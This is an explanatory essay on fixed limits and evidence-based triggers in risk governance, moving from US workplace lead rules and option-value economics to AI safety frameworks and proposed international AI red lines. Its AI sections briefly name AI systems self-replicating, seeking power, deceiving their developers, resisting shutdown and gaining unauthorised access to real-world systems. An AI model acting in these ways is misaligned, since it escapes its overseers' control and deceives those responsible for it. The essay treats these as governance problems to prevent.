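# Fixed lines and evidence-based triggers in risk governance: when to hold and when to act

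## What fixed lines and trigger points are

Risk governance means deciding how far people may go with an activity that can do serious harm, and what they must do as they get closer to that harm. It relies heavily on two kinds of limit. A fixed line is a point at which the activity must stop, regardless of what anyone would gain by continuing. A trigger point is a level at which a further measure begins, such as closer measurement, extra protection or a pause. Regulators have long used both in workplaces, fisheries and drug trials. Since late 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI systems have published similar limits for themselves, while the science of AI risk is still young.

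### A rule that contains both

The US rule on lead in workplace air is an ordinary example. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Lead* standard, which covers most workplaces outside construction and farming, sets two concentrations for the air around a worker, both averaged over eight hours. The lower is an "action level" of 30 micrograms per cubic metre, and the upper is a "permissible exposure limit" of 50.

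At 30, work can continue, but the employer must measure the air at least every six months until two consecutive measurements, taken at least a week apart, are below 30. The employer must also offer a blood test every six months to anyone who works at that level for more than 30 days a year. Above 50, the employer must reduce exposure, first through ventilation and changed working methods and then through respirators for whatever exposure remains, and must measure the air every quarter in the meantime. Longer shifts have a lower limit, 400 divided by the hours worked, so the limit for a ten-hour day is 40.

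If a routine blood test and a follow-up both show 60 micrograms of lead or more per 100 grams of blood, the employer must move the worker out of any job with lead exposure at or above the action level. The worker returns after two consecutive tests below 40. The gap between the two levels prevents the repeated moves in and out of the job that a single cut-off could cause when a worker's blood lead hovers around it. The employer also maintains the worker's pay and seniority for up to 18 months of removal, which takes away one reason to avoid the test.

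The gap between 30 and 50 also allows for measurement error. OSHA accepts air measurements with an error of up to 20 per cent either way, at 95 per cent confidence, so a true exposure of 50 might read as 40. That reading would require nothing of the employer if 50 were the only number in the rule, but because the action level is 30, the employer must keep measuring.

Lead illustrates the structure well, but it shouldn't be used for more than that. It is a familiar poison, air samples measure it directly, and employers can move the people at risk elsewhere. Few of these advantages apply to a new technology.

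### The terms

A *fixed line* is a limit that nobody may trade against the benefits of a particular case. The reason for having one is that the harm beyond it is irreversible, meaning that nobody can repair it at any feasible cost within the time that matters to those affected. A fish stock that would recover in two centuries is, for the village that lives off it, gone. (Some proposals in AI policy call their limits "red lines".)

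A *trigger point*, or trigger, is the level of a measured quantity at which a response agreed in advance begins. The measured quantity is called the *indicator*, such as the concentration of lead in the air, the number of fish in a stock, or a model's score on a test. Without the advance agreement, people would still have to argue about what to do when the indicator reached that level.

*Lead time* is the time needed to put a response in place after deciding to respond. Suppose that exposure in a workshop is rising by 2 micrograms a month and that new ventilation takes six months to install. If a manager orders it when exposure is at 30, it will be running when exposure reaches 42. If the manager waits until 45, exposure will pass the fixed line of 50 during the third month and reach 57 before the ventilation is running. So a trigger that protects a fixed line has to be set short of it, and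 a slower response needs an earlier trigger.

Limits can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is costly action against a harm that was not real or was much smaller than feared, as when an employer sends a worker home on full pay because a laboratory spoiled a blood sample. The follow-up test is presumably meant to prevent this. A *missed harm* is a failure to act in time against a real harm. The lead limits seem to have missed a good deal of harm. According to the California Department of Public Health, the state's earlier standard allowed lead levels that can result in serious illness and death, primarily from cardiovascular disease. That standard used the same 30 and 50, so a worker who breathed 25 micrograms every day for years triggered no repeat measurements. A lower trigger would have caught such cases, but it would also have meant more testing of people who would never have fallen ill.

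### "Fixed" and "permanent"

UC Davis' *Cal/OSHA Update to Lead Standard* reports that California has since replaced its 1978 standard, lowering the exposure limit from 50 to 10 and the action level from 30 to 2. PRISM, a risk pool for public agencies in the state, told its members that the new figures took effect on 1 January 2025. At the federal level, OSHA's *Lead Exposure in Construction* (1993) lowered the limit for construction workers from 200 to 50 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). OSHA (2022) has also acknowledged in a letter that the blood lead levels at which employers must remove workers no longer match current medical guidelines, and said that it was reviewing them.

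These limits are still fixed, because a person who wants an exception in a particular case cannot decide to make one. A foundry owner with a rush order cannot let exposure rise to 70 micrograms for a week because the order is valuable. A regulator can, however, change the limit for every foundry at once, after public notice and on new medical evidence.

By this strict definition, the lead limit is only roughly a fixed line. Employers who can show that ventilation and better working methods cannot feasibly bring the air down to 50 may stop at the lowest level they can reach and use respirators to make up the difference. Small non-ferrous foundries need only reach 75 through ventilation and working methods. The limit on what a worker inhales stays in force, so the exceptions mostly affect how employers meet it, but they are still a concession to cost. The harm is also only partly irreversible.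 A fatal heart attack is permanent, but the rule for returning to work is based on the expectation that lead in the blood will fall with time.

### The precautionary principle and its gaps

Regulators who set such limits seldom have all the evidence they want. The usual justification for acting anyway is the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. These rules vary widely in strength.

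The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective protection of the environment merely because the science is still uncertain. States apply the approach "according to their capabilities". Principle 15 rules out only one reason for delay. A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much, or because it suspects that the threat is not serious.

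The strong version moves the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity, who has to show that it is safe before it goes ahead. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 came close to this for activities whose possible harms people do not fully understand. Environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in the United States, said in 1998 that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

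Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent that a single animal study has linked to liver damage. Under the weak version, the factory cannot avoid regulation just by pointing out that one study is not proof. But Principle 15 does not specify whether one study is enough to act on, or whether the right action is a warning label, a ventilation rule or a ban. The condition that measures be cost-effective also gives little guidance, because the benefit is the harm avoided, and nobody knows how large that harm would be.

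Under the strong version, the factory has to run the studies, but no finite number of studies can show that a substance never harms anyone. Somebody therefore has to decide how many studies are enough, what results are required, and how much remaining doubt is tolerable. The principle doesn't set any of these, nor does it specify whether the factory may run a small trial while the studies continue. It also leaves out what people lose by waiting, which can be serious if the new solvent would replace a worse one.

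Both versions therefore leave open how much evidence is enough, what action should follow and what cost is acceptable. A trigger can settle these questions, because the parties must agree on the indicator level that prompts action and on the response, and must face the cost when they do. Parties that adopt a fixed line settle the question of cost for all cases instead of reopening it for each one. The principle itself gives little guidance on whether these choices have been made well.

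### The same structure in AI

The main case uses several terms from AI policy. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that currently exists, so a model can leave this category without changing. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Some existing rules use training compute as their indicator. A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or guide someone through a laboratory procedure. A *safeguard* is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or restricting access to it.

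A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards tied to them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Much of the content of these frameworks consists of *if-then commitments*, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop.

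Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, described the structure in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his example, the "if" part is that a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He calls this a tripwire capability, and others call it a *capability threshold*. He suggests that the person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything over 10 per cent.

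The "then" part has two conditions. The developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse. A developer who cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expects this to mean, in practice, pausing further development when warning signs appear.

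Those warning signs serve the same purpose as the 30-microgram level for lead. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has the dangerous capability, in which ordinary people would try to make and release a weapon with its help. Most evaluations instead pose easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them probably lacks the capability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. With lead, anyone can see how wide the margin is because 30 and 50 are on the same scale. But a biology test score and a novice's chance of building a weapon have no common unit, so the width of the buffer is largely a matter of judgement.

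Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon can expect important protections soon, while those who expect it late or never can expect to have to do little beyond testing. He acknowledges several weaknesses. Testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, and voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. The format also suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He also allows for an "escape clause", under which a developer may drop the commitment if a rival who has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause may well be prudent, but a promise that contains one is not a fixed line.

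In 2024, Karnofsky thought the best models probably lacked the capability in his example. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models, either because of early warnings in testing or because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

The problem is acute for AI because the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while studies of their effects take time and a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. This mismatch underlies what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Even for lead, a poison that does not change, California kept the same figures from 1978 until 2025.

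### The order of the decisions

Setting these kinds of limits involves several decisions, and the earlier ones constrain the later ones. For example, people have to choose what to measure before they can choose a level.

1. Which harms deserve a fixed line, and which can a trigger handle?
2. Is there reason enough to act before the science is mature?
3. What should the trigger measure?
4. At what level of that indicator should the response begin?
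5. What is the response, and who has the authority to order it?
6. How will people judge whether the indicator has reached the level, when measurements are noisy and some of those involved would prefer a particular answer?
7. How should the trigger change as evidence grows, and does the new evidence reopen any of the decisions above?

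## Deciding which harms get a fixed line

Fixed lines are for irreversible harm, but irreversibility alone does not settle which harms should have one, because many irreversible losses are small and some reversible ones are enormous. In the 1970s, economists worked out what irreversibility adds to an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Their result is weaker than its reputation, because it supports waiting in order to learn but not a permanent ban.

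### Waiting in order to learn

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, both published in 1974, examine choices that people can delay but cannot reverse once made. The standard illustration is a forest whose owner can clear it this year or next. If she clears it this year, she will have nothing left to decide next year.

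Suppose that a government has to decide whether to permit a new industrial process. Permitting it now brings an immediate gain of 10. Later, the process turns out to be either harmless, which brings another 40, or harmful, which brings a loss of 50 that nobody can by then prevent. The probability is 0.6 that it is harmless and 0.4 that it is harmful, so permitting it now is worth

10 + (0.6 × 40) − (0.4 × 50) = 14.

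If the government waits, it gives up the first 10. If it learns the truth in the meantime, it will permit the process only if the process is harmless, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 40 = 24. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble as before, but without the early gain the gamble is worth 24 − 20 = 4.

Learning is therefore worth 20 to a government that holds back. This is the *quasi-option value*, the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, which is the average result of making the best choice in each possible state of the world (24 here) minus the result of the single choice that is best on average (4). The difference is never negative, because adapting the choice to the facts does at least as well as picking one option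 for every case. The calculation does not assume that the government is averse to risk.

Some economists would give a different figure for the same situation. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the best choice available if the government had to commit now, which gives 24 − 14 = 10. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two kinds of measure are related. Under either measure, the government should wait.

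A real government may learn nothing while it waits. If the truth comes out during the wait with probability r, holding back is worth 24r + 4(1 − r), or 4 + 20r, which exceeds the 14 from going ahead only when r is greater than one half. At r = 0.25, holding back is worth 9, so the government should go ahead, even though the possible harm is just as irreversible as before. The OECD makes the general point that people who cannot resolve their ignorance gain nothing by delay.

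Whether a pause helps therefore depends largely on where the knowledge comes from. The owner of the forest can wait and learn as biologists catalogue its species. But people learn much of what they know about a drug or a piece of software by using it, so halting its use also halts that learning. Anyone who proposes a pause in order to learn more should be able to say what people would learn during it and how likely they are to learn it.

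A permanent ban is worth zero in the example, which is even less than holding back and learning nothing. An OECD example about a forest shows why. Keeping the forest for two periods is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while keeping it for the first period and then clearing it is worth 140. If the forest does not prove valuable, an owner who waited to decide can clear it and get 140, but one who promised to preserve it forever gets only 60. As long as some possible discovery would justify clearing the forest, the owner loses value by making the promise and gains nothing in return.

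The effect may also be fairly small. Few economists have tried to measure it, but the OECD cites a 2002 estimate by Bulte and colleagues for tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified more conservation there but mattered considerably less than conventional valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

### Grounds for a permanent line

A permanent line needs some reason to think that no discovery would justify crossing it, or that people would handle the discovery badly.

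One reason is that studies can be wrong. If scientists in the example declare the process harmless and have a probability e of being wrong, permitting it is still worthwhile when e is below 40/(40 + 50), or about 44 per cent. Any decent study can meet that standard. If the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 50, e has to be below about 1 in 25,000, and few sciences are that reliable about anything new. Waiting for a study that reliable has no natural end, so the government might as well make the delay permanent.

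Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an agricultural economist, argued for a lasting limit on different grounds in *Resource Conservation* (1952). Many living resources have what he called a critical zone, a state so depleted that halting and reversing the decline would no longer be economic. His *safe minimum standard* is to keep the resource out of that zone. For a fish stock, the standard might be a minimum number of breeding adults, and for farmland a maximum rate of erosion. Managers need to know roughly where the critical zone begins and what it costs to stay out, and Ciriacy-Wantrup thought this cost would usually be small next to the possible loss. They don't have to estimate what a species might one day be worth, or how likely anyone is to find a use for it.

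Richard Bishop, in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), added that society should keep to the standard unless the cost is unacceptably large. That makes the rule easier to accept but less fixed, since somebody has to decide what cost is unacceptable. It still differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because protection is the default, and a modest net benefit is not enough to override it.

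Martin Weitzman's argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) concerns the size of the loss. He considered *fat-tailed* risks, in which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. For instance, if the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x, losses between 1 and 2 contribute about 0.7 to the expected loss. Each further doubling, starting with losses between 2 and 4, adds the same amount, so the total has no limit. If the chance were 1/x² instead, the contributions would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total would be 2. In the fat-tailed case, the expected loss depends almost entirely on disasters that nobody has ever observed. Weitzman showed that if uncertainty about warming has this form, and if welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society's expected loss can be infinite, in which case ordinary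 cost-benefit analysis cannot produce an answer.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions are narrow. The tail has to be fat enough, and welfare has to be able to fall without limit. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin. He also stressed that people can change course as they learn more about the climate.

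Nordhaus seems to be right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. It would also be useless as a guide to spending, because nobody can spend without limit on each of several possible catastrophes. Still, where nobody can name a ceiling for the loss, an average over past experience is little guide to how large it could be, and people who weigh benefits case by case will tend to leave out the extreme losses, which matter most.

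In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling discusses how people keep to limits once they have them. Armies in the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas against each other, and Schelling asked whether they could have settled tacitly on any other rule. "No gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and in what circumstances, and each side could tell at once if the other had broken that rule. He thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons worked similarly. An army could build a small nuclear weapon no more destructive than a large conventional bomb, but if the limit were set at any particular explosive power, someone could argue for one slightly higher.

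Schelling's argument gives a reason to draw a line at zero, or at some difference in kind, even if a more generous limit would be safe in theory. Such a line also forbids some harmless cases. The argument doesn't identify which harms deserve a line, since it applies to any limit that people have a motive to wear down. It also helps little once people have begun doing a little of the forbidden thing, because "none" is then no longer the obvious place to stop.

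### Two objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that nearly everything is irreversible in some sense. Deaths are irreversible, and so are trivial losses such as a wasted afternoon. Precautions can also have irreversible effects. If a government bans a pesticide and the harvest fails, lifting the ban does not bring back the people who starved. So if irreversibility alone justified a fixed line, it could justify one against the pesticide and another against the ban.

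Sunstein defended precaution against harms that are both irreversible and serious, provided that regulators also count the irreversible losses that precaution causes. If "irreversible" means beyond feasible repair, the term excludes a wasted afternoon but still covers a famine caused by a fixed line. Anyone who proposes a fixed line therefore has to ask the same questions about the line as about the activity it restricts.

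Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) showed that the prospect of better information can favour either more or less caution today, depending on the shape of the costs and benefits. Arrow and Fisher got a clear answer because only the development was irreversible in their model. Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) examined greenhouse gases, where precaution can mean building expensive equipment that has no other use. The OECD likewise counts both the warming and the unrecoverable money spent on control as irreversibilities in climate policy.

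Learning can favour less caution. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and has no resale value. There is a 0.4 probability that the threat is real, in which case an unprotected society would lose 60. If nobody will learn anything more, the safeguard is worth buying because 20 is less than the expected loss of 24. But if society will learn the truth in a year, and would lose 10 in that year if the threat is real, waiting is better. A society that waits loses 10 and then spends 20 on the safeguard if the threat is real, and loses nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 12. If the loss during the unprotected year were more than 30, buying at once would again be better.

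Members of the public seem to reason in a similar way. The OECD describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) on cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents could have the improvement now or put off the decision for a year and learn more about its value. The cost they attached to committing early was more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay, though the figure is rough because there were only 158 respondents.

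These results do not rule out fixed lines, but they do mean that the case for one is strongest when the harm during the wait is irreversible and the precaution is easy to undo. A government can lift a prohibition more easily than it can recover the cost of a sea wall. But a prohibition that lasts decades may close an industry and scatter the people who knew how to run it.

### Four questions to ask of a harm

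Anyone who wants a fixed line against some harm should be able to answer four questions about it.

1. *Can anyone repair it?* If people can put the damage right at a feasible cost and in time, then compensation or a trigger will usually do.
2. *How large could it be?* It matters here whether anyone can name a ceiling, as well as what the most likely loss is.
3. *Would people see it in time?* If an indicator moves early enough to allow for the lead time of the response, a trigger can give the same protection and allow more of the activity.
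4. *Does it spread?* When a harm stays in one town, the neighbours can help and can learn from it. When it spreads by itself, one person's breach becomes everyone's problem.

A fixed line makes most sense for a harm that is very large, cannot be repaired, and would not be noticed in time. If the harm also spreads, it is likely to be larger and harder to repair. A harm that lacks one of the three main features is usually better suited to a trigger. Lead exposure, for example, suits a trigger because employers can measure it long before a worker becomes ill.

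### What people have proposed for AI

In March 2024, scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere drew up the best-known early list of red lines for AI at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's express approval and help. It also proposes that no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence", or substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Silicon UK reports two more lines, one against systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and one against systems that deceive their makers about the likelihood of crossing the other lines.

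The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed the call. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse any particular line, but its examples include bans on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons, on social scoring, and on developing systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of them.

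The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is already law. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, lists some of the practices it prohibits: subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, public social scoring, and certain uses of real-time remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

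Governments have done much less than the Global Call asked. Its organisers suggested that, by the end of 2026, states could start work on a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could open treaty talks. They also hoped the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, would define a set of lines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used that meeting to appeal for worldwide controls, and a second dialogue is due in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

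In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that 22 political leaders initially signed. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China was among the signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The statement is closer to a trigger than to a red line, because crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting and nothing beyond the threshold is forbidden.

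dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the closing declaration a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The Global Call's deadline, about five weeks away, looked out of reach.

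Negotiations over autonomous weapons suggest that narrowing the subject would not necessarily speed up an agreement. Two days before the Barbados declaration, states meeting in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes that the convention they met under works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. On AI more broadly, governments also disagree about which dangers matter. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a sharp divide between developed and developing countries.

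### How the proposals fare

Help with biological weapons qualifies for a fixed line on all four questions. Deaths are permanent, nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release, and the number of deaths has no obvious ceiling. Someone preparing an attack at home may give no warning, and the disease spreads by itself. Chemical weapons are a weaker case because a nerve agent doesn't multiply, though the deaths are just as permanent.

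Delegating a nuclear launch to an AI system also qualifies for a fixed line. The loss would be vast and permanent, and people might have only minutes to notice a mistaken launch. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of these decisions. A fixed line here gives up fairly little, since few people want AI systems to make them.

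Self-replication is harder to judge. If an AI system copies itself onto two known servers, an engineer can delete the copies. If it can make copies faster than people find them, the harm may be beyond repair, but its size depends on what else the system can do. There is a good argument for drawing a fixed line at replication that people could not reverse and setting a trigger some way before it.

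Cyberattacks vary in how far their harm can be repaired. Banks can often restore their records, and insurers can pay for financial losses, so the IDAIS line is too wide if it covers every serious theft. An attack that cuts off a city's power in winter is different because people could die. The Norwegian and Finnish statement says that capable AI systems have recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. If people can still repair the results of such a breach, it is better treated as a warning that should trigger a response than as the brink of irreversible harm.

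Judged by these questions, most of the practices the EU prohibits are weak candidates for a fixed line. A government can see a social scoring scheme operating, abolish it, and compensate some of the people it hurt. The ban rests instead on the idea that officials should not treat people this way, whatever the benefits. That can be a good reason for a ban, but it has little to do with irreversibility. Mass surveillance may be a stronger candidate, because a government that watches everyone could make itself very hard to remove. But the ban on real-time biometric identification has exceptions for law enforcement, such as searching for missing people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, so it is not a fixed line by the strict definition.

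Several other proposals are called red lines but would work as triggers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites OpenAI's promise to halt development of models above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified suitable safeguards. Development can resume once it has done so, which makes the promise an if-then commitment. The IDAIS line on self-improvement is also conditional, since human approval and assistance would lift it.

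### What people can check before a breach

The proposals also differ in what they limit. Some limit *uses*, meaning what people do with an AI system. Others limit the system's own *behaviour*, whether or not a person asked for it. Limits can also apply to *capabilities*, meaning what a system could do even if it never does it, or to *outcomes*, meaning what happens in the world as a result. The IDAIS list includes a capability (being able to copy itself), a behaviour (seeking power) and an outcome (serious financial losses).

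| Limit on | Example | Check before a breach | Check after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Social scoring | Seldom, unless the user has to declare the purpose in advance | Usually, through complaints and inspections |
| Behaviour | Breaking into a computer system | Partly: tests can reveal the behaviour but cannot rule it out | Usually, if records survive |
| Capabilities | Being able to copy itself unaided | Often: one success in an isolated test is enough, but a failure proves little | Yes, but the check comes too late to prevent the breach |
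| Outcomes | Serious financial losses from a cyberattack | Only as an estimate | Yes, though the cause may be in dispute |

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* draws a similar distinction between how people use AI and how AI systems behave. Governments normally enforce limits on use by punishing people who break them. For limits on behaviour, they can also set design requirements that a system must meet before release. Punishment works poorly for harms that pass the four questions, because it comes after the damage and the person responsible may not be there to punish. For those harms, a line on capabilities or behaviour is more useful than a line on the outcome, even though people care about the outcome.

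The contributors also want a line to be clear, obviously justified and universal. They concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as useful advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. Yet the potential harm makes weapons assistance one of the strongest candidates for a fixed line. A ban on self-replication has the opposite problem, because the actions are identifiable but the harm varies from case to case.

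*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's site, proposes a way to make vague lines usable. Regulators first describe definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. In biology, a textbook account of how viruses infect cells could be classed as acceptable, and detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious as unacceptable. The method works less well for power seeking. The post suggests defining it along the lines of an action that makes the system substantially more capable of achieving its goals in future. Read literally, that definition could include an AI assistant installing useful software.

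Even with clear definitions, it would be hard to prove that a system will not cross a line. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* states that developers must demonstrate this to their national authorities. The OECD-hosted post says that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot do so. Nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough to predict what the models will do, and the models learn largely by imitating people, who do not always behave safely.

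More testing gives only limited assurance. If testers try 3,000 randomly chosen requests and see no violation, they can be 95 per cent confident that the system violates the line on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. But people who want to misuse a system search for a request that works rather than choosing at random, and once they find one they can use it again.

The OECD-hosted post argues that regulators should demand the proof anyway, as they do from nuclear operators, because the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs and not on what developers can currently show. If the answer about language models is right, this amounts to a ban on many of them until someone finds a better way to build or test them. Such a ban might be reasonable if it prevents engineered pandemics, but it would be absurd as a way to prevent defamation, which is also among the World Economic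 Forum's examples and which courts can deal with afterwards. Regulators therefore have to decide which harms get a line before they decide how much proof to demand.

Regulators may sometimes be able to replace a line that nobody can check with one that inspectors can. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2025) records a meeting of 76 experts in London, where participants discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time. An inspector with access to the code and the running system could look for this before release, without judging whether the system is seeking power. The ban would also produce false alarms, since it would cover a harmless program that learns its owner's habits.

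Participants were less hopeful about limiting the broader practice of using AI to improve AI. It has already begun and is increasing gradually, so they expected any particular limit to look arbitrary. They also expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions.

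## Deciding whether to act before the science is mature

Once a government has decided that a harm deserves a fixed line or a trigger, it still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. How strong it needs to be depends on the burden a measure would impose and how much harm it could prevent, so a government may reasonably act on a 5 per cent chance of harm in one case and refuse to act on a 50 per cent chance in another. People often assume instead that the science must reach a certain standard of proof before anyone can act.

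### The break-even probability

Suppose that a measure costs C, and that the threat it addresses has a probability p of being real. A real threat would cause a loss L, and the measure would avert a share e of that loss. The expected benefit is p × e × L, so the measure is worth its cost when

p > C / (eL).

If the measure costs 2 billion and would avert half of a 200 billion loss, the break-even probability is 2/(0.5 × 200), or 2 per cent. If the probability is 5 per cent, the expected benefit is 5 billion, so acting now is worth 3 billion after the cost.

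A government that took 50 such measures, each against a different threat with a 2 per cent chance of being real, would expect 49 false alarms. It would spend 100 billion, at 2 billion per measure, and avert a loss of 100 billion in the one real case. Requiring 95 per cent certainty before acting would suit a measure that cost 95 billion. The rule also assumes that society is indifferent to risk. If people dread large losses out of proportion to their size, they should act at a lower probability.

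### Waiting a year to find out

The government could instead pay for a year of research first. Suppose the research is cheap and will settle whether the threat is real. There is a 5 per cent chance that the threat is real, in which case the government takes the measure and gains 98 billion (100 billion averted minus 2 billion spent). Otherwise it spends nothing on the measure. Waiting is therefore worth 0.05 × 98 billion, or 4.9 billion, provided no harm arrives in the meantime.

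Let h be the chance that a real threat does its damage during that year, in which case the government loses the 100 billion that earlier action would have saved. Assume for simplicity that it still pays for the measure when the results come in. The possible loss reduces the value of waiting by 0.05 × h × 100, or 5h, to 4.9 − 5h. Acting now is worth 3, so study is the better choice only if h is below 1.9/5, or 38 per cent. The 1.9 billion is the expected saving from not spending 2 billion on a threat that has a 95 per cent chance of being unreal.

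| Probability that the threat is real | Value of acting now (billions) | Value of a year's study (billions) | Study is better if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1.96 − 2h | 98% |
| 5% | 3 | 4.9 − 5h | 38% |
| 10% | 8 | 9.8 − 10h | 18% |
| 20% | 18 | 19.6 − 20h | 8% |

The case for waiting weakens quickly as the threat becomes more likely, because waiting is less likely to save the government the cost of the measure and the government has more to lose from delay. Below the break-even point, study can be worthwhile even though acting now is not. For example, when p is 1 per cent, acting now loses 1 billion on average, while a year's study is worth 0.98 − h.

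Few studies settle a question in a year. If r is the chance of a clear answer, and the government takes the measure anyway when the answer is unclear, waiting is worth 3 + 1.9r − 5h. That is better than acting now only if h is below 0.38r. If r is 25 per cent, for example, h has to be below 9.5 per cent. The reasoning is the same as for quasi-option value, except that it also counts damage that may happen during the delay.

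### The inputs that are missing

Immature science is weakest on p and h. A young field has few past cases from which to estimate how often such threats prove real, and it is often harder to predict when a harm will arrive than whether it will. How well a safeguard works is also uncertain until people have used it in practice. Similar disasters may suggest the order of magnitude of L. The cost is usually the best known of the five inputs, although officials can overlook costs that fall on people far from the measure.

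A government only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even point. Suppose experts' estimates run from 0.5 to 20 per cent. They should all prefer a measure with the same effect to doing nothing if it cost 0.2 billion, since its break-even point would be 0.2 per cent, but none of them should if it cost 30 billion, which would raise the break-even point to 30 per cent. Their disagreement matters for measures whose break-even points fall within the range of their estimates, such as the one that costs 2 billion, and research on p is most useful for these measures.

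When the science is immature, it makes sense to look first for cheap, reversible measures. Expensive measures need better evidence, because whether they are justified depends on numbers that nobody has yet.

The rule is much less helpful when the possible loss is enormous, as in Weitzman's fat-tailed risks. With a loss of 200 trillion, the break-even point for the 2 billion measure falls to 0.002 per cent, which is too low for a young science to test. Anyone who relies on a very large L therefore needs some evidence that the threat in question is more likely than the many others people could imagine.

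### Missed harms and false alarms

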